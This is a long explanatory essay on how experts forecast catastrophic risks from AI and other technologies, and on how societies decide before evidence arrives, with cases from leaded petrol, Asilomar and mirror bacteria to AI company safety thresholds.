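The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Part of the gap on AI came from different views about how powerful it would become. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI would match people across most tasks by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to about 1%. Some forecasters also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from reaching them. Someone who accepts this argument could still expect a disaster that kills billions.

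About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that about half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, so their median isn't a reliable guide to what all specialists think.

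Small probabilities are also hard to express. In a separate survey of the public, the typical estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, which is plausible, but nobody had tested this.

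In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion, which they find puzzling if people were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

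The disagreement may have less damning explanations. Several participants complained that the discussion took place in slow comment threads, where replies could take a week and many notes were hasty. One had often changed their mind in conversation but never in a thread like that. Two people can also reason well and still disagree if they started far apart and heard nothing decisive.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

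The organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

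| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models probably caused all of them. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would treat them as independent and make them about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5, which is modest evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better.

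The experts did worse on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. So the experts may have been right about AI simply because they expected more technological change of every kind.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

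The accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long term as the less accurate ones, with correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk all close to zero. This isn't a very demanding test, since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. But a better test might not settle the matter either. The people most and least worried about AI had made similar forecasts on 45 short-term questions, so the outcomes would do little to show which group is right about the long term.

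Scoring rules also reveal little about very small probabilities. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if it does not, because otherwise nobody will be left to score them. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an expert who said 3% would then score 0.0009 and a superforecaster who said 0.38% would score 0.00001. That difference is about a hundredth of the difference between the scores for forecasts of 50% and 60% on an ordinary event that happens.

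*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Each forecaster predicts what other skilled forecasters will say, and the organisers can score this prediction straight away. In the tournament, forecasters who did this well gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. That is some evidence for the lower figures, since predicting other people's judgements requires understanding their reasons. But forecasters who share the majority's mistakes also score well.

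Short-term forecasts are more useful for judging how fast AI is improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because forecasters can learn from the results. It cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Forecasts for 2025 were better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the median forecast was fairly close on four tests and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measured hacking skills.

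### What newer panels expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts and superforecasters had nearly converged on how much AI would change society by 2040. Both groups had raised their expectations over nine months, the superforecasters by more.

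AI was still advancing faster than the panel expected. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

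The next survey, a month later, asked the experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 1% and 10% by the same dates if it progresses rapidly. Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how likely rapid progress is. These estimates also can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%, which was for extinction.

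Another group of experts gave figures that look far more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them each other's reasons between rounds. Assuming that nobody took new precautions, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

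Much of the difference comes from how "catastrophe" is defined. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. Ten per cent of humanity, by comparison, is more than 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also report averages instead of medians, and a few very high estimates can raise an average a lot. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% but the average is almost 6%.

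Even so, the two panels seem to disagree. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Experts in the other survey gave a higher figure for one kind of risk alone, even though they were mostly given a stricter threshold and slightly less time. Intangible harms may account for some of this, but the disagreement is a good reason not to quote either number as what "experts" think. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

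Readers can also misunderstand what a panel was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its monthly survey with *Introducing LEAP* and later had to correct its report. The report had presented the answers to one question as ordinary forecasts, but the question had asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement.

### Nielsen's three paradoxes

If months of argument change few minds, the arguments may be weak. Nielsen thinks they are weak on both sides of the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. He describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that would make strong arguments hard to produce whether or not the danger is real, so he doesn't blame the people arguing.

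The best evidence for a way to kill everyone would be a detailed, checkable plan, but publishing the plan would create the danger. Even a hint can be dangerous. Ted Taylor, who designed American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people came up with plausible designs for home-made bombs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

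Critics often complain that people who fear AI never explain exactly how it would cause a disaster. Nielsen replies that careful people would leave out details that could help someone cause one, so their absence is weak evidence of safety. That seems right, but people with no workable scenario would be just as vague, so the absence isn't evidence of danger either. A government can get around this problem by having experts check a scenario in secret, as Los Alamos did when it studied whether a bomb could ignite the air. Scientists can also explain a mechanism without giving a recipe, as biologists recently did for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Several of these biologists had been working towards such organisms and publicly gave up the work. The problem hardly arises with accidents, because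 describing how a power grid might collapse mostly helps the people trying to prevent it.

Nielsen's second paradox is that a convincing warning may lead people to prevent the harm, which then makes the warning look mistaken. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, which some people credited to the repairs and others took as a sign that the danger had been a hoax.

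A quiet New Year is consistent with both explanations, so the better evidence comes from places that had made few repairs. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious problems. He concluded that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted, and that many organisations could have waited to see what broke. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since those who did least often depended less on computers or used software that its makers had already fixed. Some missed faults also did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. The repairs probably prevented a good deal of trouble, but the most frightening predictions likely overstated the damage that would have occurred without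 them.

The second paradox also depends on whether the people who hear a warning can act on it. A bug in a bank's software mainly hurts the bank, which can pay programmers to fix it. Carbon dioxide is harder to control because each country pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit. Nielsen credits fears about the climate with part of the rapid growth in renewable energy, but the level of carbon dioxide in the air is still rising more than forty years after Charney's group reported.

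A forecaster can partly avoid the paradox by giving separate estimates for a world that responds and a world that doesn't. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if nobody acts and 5% if people do, and that without a warning there is a 20% chance that they will act. The overall risk is

$$(0.8 \times 0.40) + (0.2 \times 0.05) = 0.33$$

If a warning raises the chance of action to 90%, the risk falls to 8.5%. The forecaster's 40% was still correct, even though a disaster will probably never happen. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for estimates of this kind. When the experts assumed that people would take practical precautions, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because it suggests that people's choices make no difference.

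His third paradox is that no plan a person can describe in detail requires a superhuman mind. Someone who asks how a superintelligence could defeat humanity will either hear a plan that people could already carry out, and presumably guard against, or hear that the real plan is beyond human understanding.

This paradox is weaker than the other two. A plan may be easy to understand once someone has found it and still be very hard to find, like the solution to a puzzle. A person can also describe a plan that nobody could carry out, such as reading every line of a country's software in a day to look for flaws. And it is often possible to predict who will win without predicting how. Chess players have ratings based on their past games, and a player with an advantage of $D$ rating points can expect to score, as a share of the available points,

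$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In chess, a player rated 800 points above their opponent has an expected score of 99%. A beginner can therefore be almost sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play.

But that confidence comes from records of millions of games, and there are no records of contests between people and superintelligent machines. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. Anyone who thinks intelligence would outweigh these advantages needs a separate argument, because the chess comparison doesn't show that it would.

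### Whether people worry most about what they can't analyse

People who study threats to humanity tend to worry more about AI than about climate change, although they have much better evidence about the climate. Ben Garfinkel, who has criticised some of the best-known arguments for AI risk, suggested in an online post that the weaker evidence about AI may help explain the greater worry. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being real. If they could then study it properly, they would probably find it less serious than they had feared. They can do this for climate change, using models and historical evidence, but for AI they have only loose analogies, abstract arguments and tests on present systems, so they stay near 10%.

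If Garfinkel is right, a list of the most worrying risks will be partly a list of the hardest ones to analyse, and most of them will turn out to be false alarms. It might seem to follow that people should worry less about AI now, in anticipation. Some arithmetic shows why they shouldn't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a proper study would lower the estimate to 1%. If 10% is a fair estimate today, the other possible result must be high enough to balance it:

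$$(0.9 \times 0.01) + (0.1 \times 0.91) = 0.10$$

So there must also be a 10% chance that the study would raise the estimate to 91%. Someone in this position expects to become less worried, but is right to say 10% until the study is done. Similarly, a doctor orders a scan for a patient with a 10% chance of cancer even though the scan will probably be clear.

The argument defends the worry only if 10% was a reasonable starting estimate. A danger isn't more likely just because it is hard to reason about, so someone who started at one in a million would have no reason to move to 10%. Garfinkel notices that some people seem to start near 50% and ask what evidence there is that AI won't kill everyone. Others, including himself, start low and wait for evidence that it will. Suppose one person starts at 50% and another at 1%, and both hear an argument that they consider three times as likely to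 exist if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the first should move to 75% and the second to about 3%. Although they agree about the strength of the argument, the gap between their estimates grows from 49 to about 72 percentage points.

Different starting points may explain much of what happened in the tournament. In a 2023 follow-up, the organisers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, to work out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. But starting points can't explain everything. Nielsen observes that people also pick sides out of loyalty or self-interest, and Field's survey found that many AI researchers had never come across the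 main arguments.

Nielsen compares the dispute to an early one about the climate. Around 1900, Arrhenius thought that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, while the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström thought it would make little difference because the gas already absorbed nearly all the infrared it could. Both were able scientists reasoning from very simple models. Ångström's model left out the thin, cold air high in the atmosphere, where extra carbon dioxide still reduces the heat that escapes to space. Physicists established this in the 1950s, using computers and better measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared.

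## Deciding before the evidence arrives

When Arrhenius and Ångström disagreed about carbon dioxide, hardly anyone was waiting for the answer. Governments and companies now often have to decide about a new technology while experts still disagree, and they may have fewer options by the time the evidence arrives.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

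Leaded petrol is a good example. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Some public-health experts objected within two years, but they couldn't prove that small amounts of lead in the air would hurt anyone. Car makers then designed engines that needed the fuel. Robert Kehoe, whose research the lead industry paid for, became the leading authority on lead in the environment. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

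Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised people to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer corrigible decisions, whose errors they can find early and correct cheaply. If nobody uses a new transit line, a city can sell the buses it bought but can't recover the money it spent digging a tunnel. As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge favoured keeping several technologies in use, building many small units instead of a few large ones, and choosing options with low fixed costs when the cost of fixing a mistake is unknown. He was wary of projects that take a long time to build, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the Space Shuttle.

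This flexibility often costs money, because large units are cheaper to run. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but didn't explain how to identify them or give them real influence. A more basic limit is that some errors can't be corrected, such as releasing a microbe that then reproduces in the wild.

### Why some risks are easier to control

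In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the law professor Edward Parson argues that Collingridge's dilemma is real but much worse for some technologies than for others. He separates how well people understand the way a technology causes harm from how much power they have to intervene, both of which Collingridge had tied to the technology's age. Looking back over about forty years, Parson found three kinds of risk that societies had handled fairly well and three that had caused more trouble.

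| Kind of risk | Examples | What makes it easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier:** new technology, familiar harm | Pollution from new vehicles and factories | Scientists already understand the pollutants |
| **Easier:** complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, civil aviation | A few skilled organisations run them, with several layers of protection |
| **Easier:** dangers from research itself | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Few laboratories do the work, and many need public money |
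| **Harder:** newly discovered ways of causing harm | CFCs, smog, acid rain | The product is already in wide use when scientists find the harm |
| **Harder:** harms that depend on people's reactions | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Behaviour is hard to predict and to police |
| **Harder:** technologies with vague boundaries | AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology | One name covers many activities, so rules miss their target |

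Nuclear power is a surprising success, because Collingridge considered it the clearest case of his dilemma. Parson judges it by deaths, citing a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from radiation after Chernobyl and an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Downer thinks nobody can prove that reactors are as reliable as their designers calculate. His view is compatible with Parson's comparison, because a technology can have more accidents than its designers expected and still kill fewer people than the alternative.

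Parson is less sure about the research cases. The experiments went ahead and nothing terrible happened, but he accepts that they may have been dangerous and people were lucky.

A single technology can also belong in several rows. Embryo editing, for example, carries biological risks and could put social pressure on parents. "AI" covers spam filters as well as systems that write most of a company's software, so a single rule for all of it would be too strict for some uses and too weak for others. The most capable AI is easier to control in one respect, because only a few companies can afford to train it. Those companies lose much of their control over a model if they publish it for anyone to download.

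### What it costs to wait

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would fully prevent a harm that costs 1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. Taking the precaution now costs 10 whether or not the danger is real, while never taking it costs 50 on average.

People could also wait until they learn the truth, then take the precaution only if they need it. The drawback is that they may lose control of the technology first. If the chance of this is $q$, waiting costs on average

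$$0.05 \times [(1-q) \times 10 + q \times 1{,}000] = 0.5 + 49.5q$$

The expected loss from waiting is about 5.5 if $q$ is 10%, which is less than the loss from acting now, and about 25 if $q$ is 50%, which is much more. The two options are equal when $q$ is about 19%. So two people can agree on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and still disagree about whether to act, because they disagree about how long the technology will stay controllable.

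A temporary pause can be better than either option. Suppose it costs 2 and keeps the technology under control until people learn the truth. They then have a 5% chance of needing the full precaution, which adds 0.5 on average and brings the expected cost to 2.5. But if they learn nothing during the pause, they have spent 2 and face the same choice as before.

The 5% is the least reliable number here, because people may have no good way to tell 5% from 0.5% for a technology that hasn't been built. If the chance of harm were 0.5%, the average loss from doing nothing would be only 5, and the precaution would not be worth 10.

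### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and called him to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack worried that an escaped strain might spread a cancer virus. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he put off the experiment.

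Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much simpler way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had planned. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

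About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", though many people now remember it as a model of scientists governing themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. According to Campos, the participants didn't start drawing up guidelines until lawyers brought up liability.

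They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, and riskier ones needed sealed laboratories. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. They would continue to put off the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules for the research it funded.

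Researchers then tested the fears. Volunteers in Britain swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which usually died out in their guts within days. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues worked in a high-security laboratory to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that received bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. Some other arrangements of the DNA could infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria can't edit out, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene by accident would rarely make a working protein from it.

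The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

The rules caused some trouble. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. After returning home, the team found that it had copied a rat gene by mistake. A rival group working with the company Genentech built the human gene from chemicals, which the rules did not restrict, and succeeded first.

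Asilomar is close to what Collingridge recommended. The pause lasted about seven months, and the rules that followed were easy to loosen. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the experiments and many depended on NIH funding. The polyoma work provided much better evidence than the participants had in 1975, although it tested only one virus in one kind of bacterium and so could not show that every such experiment was safe. Researchers could collect this evidence only because they could make the organism they feared and keep it contained.

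### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with the handedness of all these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) suggests in the RAND paper *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

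In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to make drugs that the body would not break down. The foundation awarded $4 million for the work, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was at the meeting, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended.

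Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, started looking into the dangers at about the same time, with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, so he asked ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't either. The group eventually asked experts to try to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human survival. Kate Adamala, who had shared the foundation's grant, was among those who changed their minds.

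In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Church, the Harvard geneticist who warned about Arctic soils, was one of them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue in steps:

1. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror ones. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.
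2. Bacteria often slip into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply.
3. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them.
4. They could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could also enable them to eat common sugars.
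5. A safeguard such as dependence on an artificial nutrient might fail, or someone might remove it.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people, but it gave no probability. It recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence of safety emerges, that funders refuse to fund such work, and that governments consider controls on a few key steps, such as making a complete mirror genome. It did not recommend new limits on most research with mirror molecules.

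Several funders have since said they won't support attempts to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026, a United Nations scientific board warned that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to build. But when Ireland reviewed the response in February 2026, no binding moratorium was in place. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* also found that governments had not yet set out policies.

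### What critics of the warning say

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would survive. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026) used mathematical models and judged it highly unlikely that mirror organisms would establish themselves widely. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, and ordinary microbes would compete for the rest.

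Six scientists, five of whom had signed the original warning, replied in July. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*, objected that the models which ruled out an invasion assumed that mirror bacteria would die as fast as ordinary ones. A simple version of the problem shows why this matters. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond divide and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay steady. Mirror bacteria grow at a fraction $g$ of that rate because they find less food, but they avoid a share $s$ of the usual deaths because viruses and predators can't attack them. Their numbers will rise if

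$$g > 1 - s$$

Any growth disadvantage will wipe them out if they avoid none of the deaths, but if they avoid 60%, they can spread while growing less than half as fast as their neighbours. Agashe and colleagues point out that the preprint's own models also showed that invasion was possible when they included predators. That seems a strong objection to the preprint's general conclusion, though it doesn't show how large $g$ and $s$ would be in a real pond.

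The immune system may also work better against mirror microbes than the warning suggests. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a coat made of a mirror amino acid, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine that produced antibodies against the coat. However, some of the body's strongest immune responses require cutting proteins into pieces, which the body probably can't do with mirror proteins.

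Researchers can't settle these questions the way the NIH settled its worries about polyoma, because they would have to build the organism, which is what they want to avoid. *Microbial Primer* instead suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, since the mismatch should be the same as for mirror bacteria on ordinary food. Other groups want to test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect mirror organisms, though no one has made one yet.

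The main policy dispute is about timing. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Ting Zhu (2025) describes how far away the technology is. His group in China took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and nobody has yet built even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu would wait until someone has done that before considering legal limits, because making a mirror version would take much longer. In the earlier example's terms, he thinks $q$ is low.

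*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping points where researchers would deliberate before going further. In a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (2025), a RAND scientist thinks the risk of waiting for those points could be high, because people who want to cause a catastrophe can't do the basic research themselves but could use what honest laboratories publish. Those laboratories might have done most of the work by the time they reached a stopping point.

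Banning mirror organisms would disrupt little research, since nobody is known to be building one. It is harder to decide whether to ban making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would ban it because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and thinks it could greatly speed up the search for drugs. Both have relevant expertise, but Zhu's laboratory would lose a major project under Adamala's rule.

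A ban is the easier choice to correct here, because a government can lift it if the fears prove mistaken. The early warning also depended on chance. Adamala wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that she joined the first discussions only because she happened to also work on biosafety, and that "relying on luck should not be standard procedure".

### Imagined technologies and false alarms

Zhu also complains that if a danger this distant justifies limits on basic research, so do many others in physics, chemistry and computing. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a related objection to speculative writing about nanotechnology in *If and Then* (2007). He noticed that such writing often begins with a possibility, for example that *if* scientists could connect brains to computers, people might be able to share thoughts. It *then* discusses the ethical problems this would cause as if the technology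 were on its way, and by the end readers have forgotten the "if". Nordmann thought that people have limited ethical concern, and that directing it at imagined technologies leaves less for existing problems.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that people should direct their concern to wherever it is likely to do the most good, whether or not the problem is speculative, and that this will sometimes be a future problem. If ethicists avoided speculation altogether, scientists would get no guidance until after they had made the important choices.

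Roache's principle seems right, but Nordmann's objection is partly that people apply it badly. Someone who has read a vivid story about a future technology may put its probability at 5% when 0.05% would be fairer, and will then misjudge where concern does the most good. The mirror-bacteria warning is less open to this criticism than most speculation, because public agencies had paid several of its authors to work towards making such bacteria.

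Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics say the principle leads to expensive false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this claim in *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms* (2013), a chapter of a European Environment Agency report. Of 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, they found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a risk that turned out not to exist. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still unsure, or no one had regulated it.

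One of the four was the swine flu of 1976. After it killed a soldier at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. A precaution can therefore do direct harm as well as cost money.

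Hansen and Tickner's result is good evidence that critics have exaggerated their examples. But the 88 cases were a collection of complaints, not a sample of regulations, so we can't conclude that only 4 in 88 precautions are unnecessary. Some false alarms also go undetected, because if a rule stops people from developing a harmless technology, nobody may ever find out that it was harmless. Most of the cases involved products or diseases that already existed, so they provide only weak evidence about warnings made decades in advance.

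### The evidence dilemma and AI thresholds

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applied a version of Collingridge's problem to AI and called it the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can improve quickly and unexpectedly, so governments may have to consider safeguards before they have strong evidence of a risk. Early safeguards may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for proof, the harm may come before they can prepare.

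One response is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger action. Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards if capability evaluations show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. This lets them put off the safeguards until they are more likely to need them. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a commentary that proposes something similar for mirror life, with "evidence gates" at which reaching a scientific milestone would trigger a new assessment.

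A threshold is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability in a company's models doubles every four months, and the safeguards take a year to build. The ability will double three times in that year, so the company has to start building the safeguards by the time its models reach one eighth of the dangerous level.

Anthropic's safety policy partly allows for acting before the evidence arrives. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies if the company either observes a large speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because waiting to observe the speed-up would have left less time to prepare.

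But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help others speed up. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

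A threshold also matters less if crossing it doesn't oblige the developer to do much. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors carried on.

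The argument against pausing alone is reasonable, within limits. Suppose four companies are considering a pause that would cost each of them 10, and together they could remove a 5% chance of a harm costing 1,000. The joint pause would cost 40 and save 50 on average. If only one company pauses, the others may still cause the harm, and the chance might fall only to 4.5%. That company would pay 10 to save an average of 5, so it would have reason to continue even if it cared about everyone's losses. Collingridge had listed competition among the obstacles to controlling a technology.

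The calculation leaves out how one company's promise affects other companies. A commitment to pause might encourage competitors to make the same promise, or give lawmakers a rule to copy, and withdrawing it makes both less likely. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement accusing Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and more than a thousand people signed it within a week.

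Voluntary thresholds also have a version of Collingridge's problem. A company can easily promise to stop at a distant threshold, but by the time it gets there, investors, customers and competitors may make stopping very expensive, and the company can then change its promise. Parson would give more of these decisions to public bodies with technical staff, which could tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more. He accepts that this would shift some power from elected lawmakers to experts, and that people would be right to ask whom those experts answer to.
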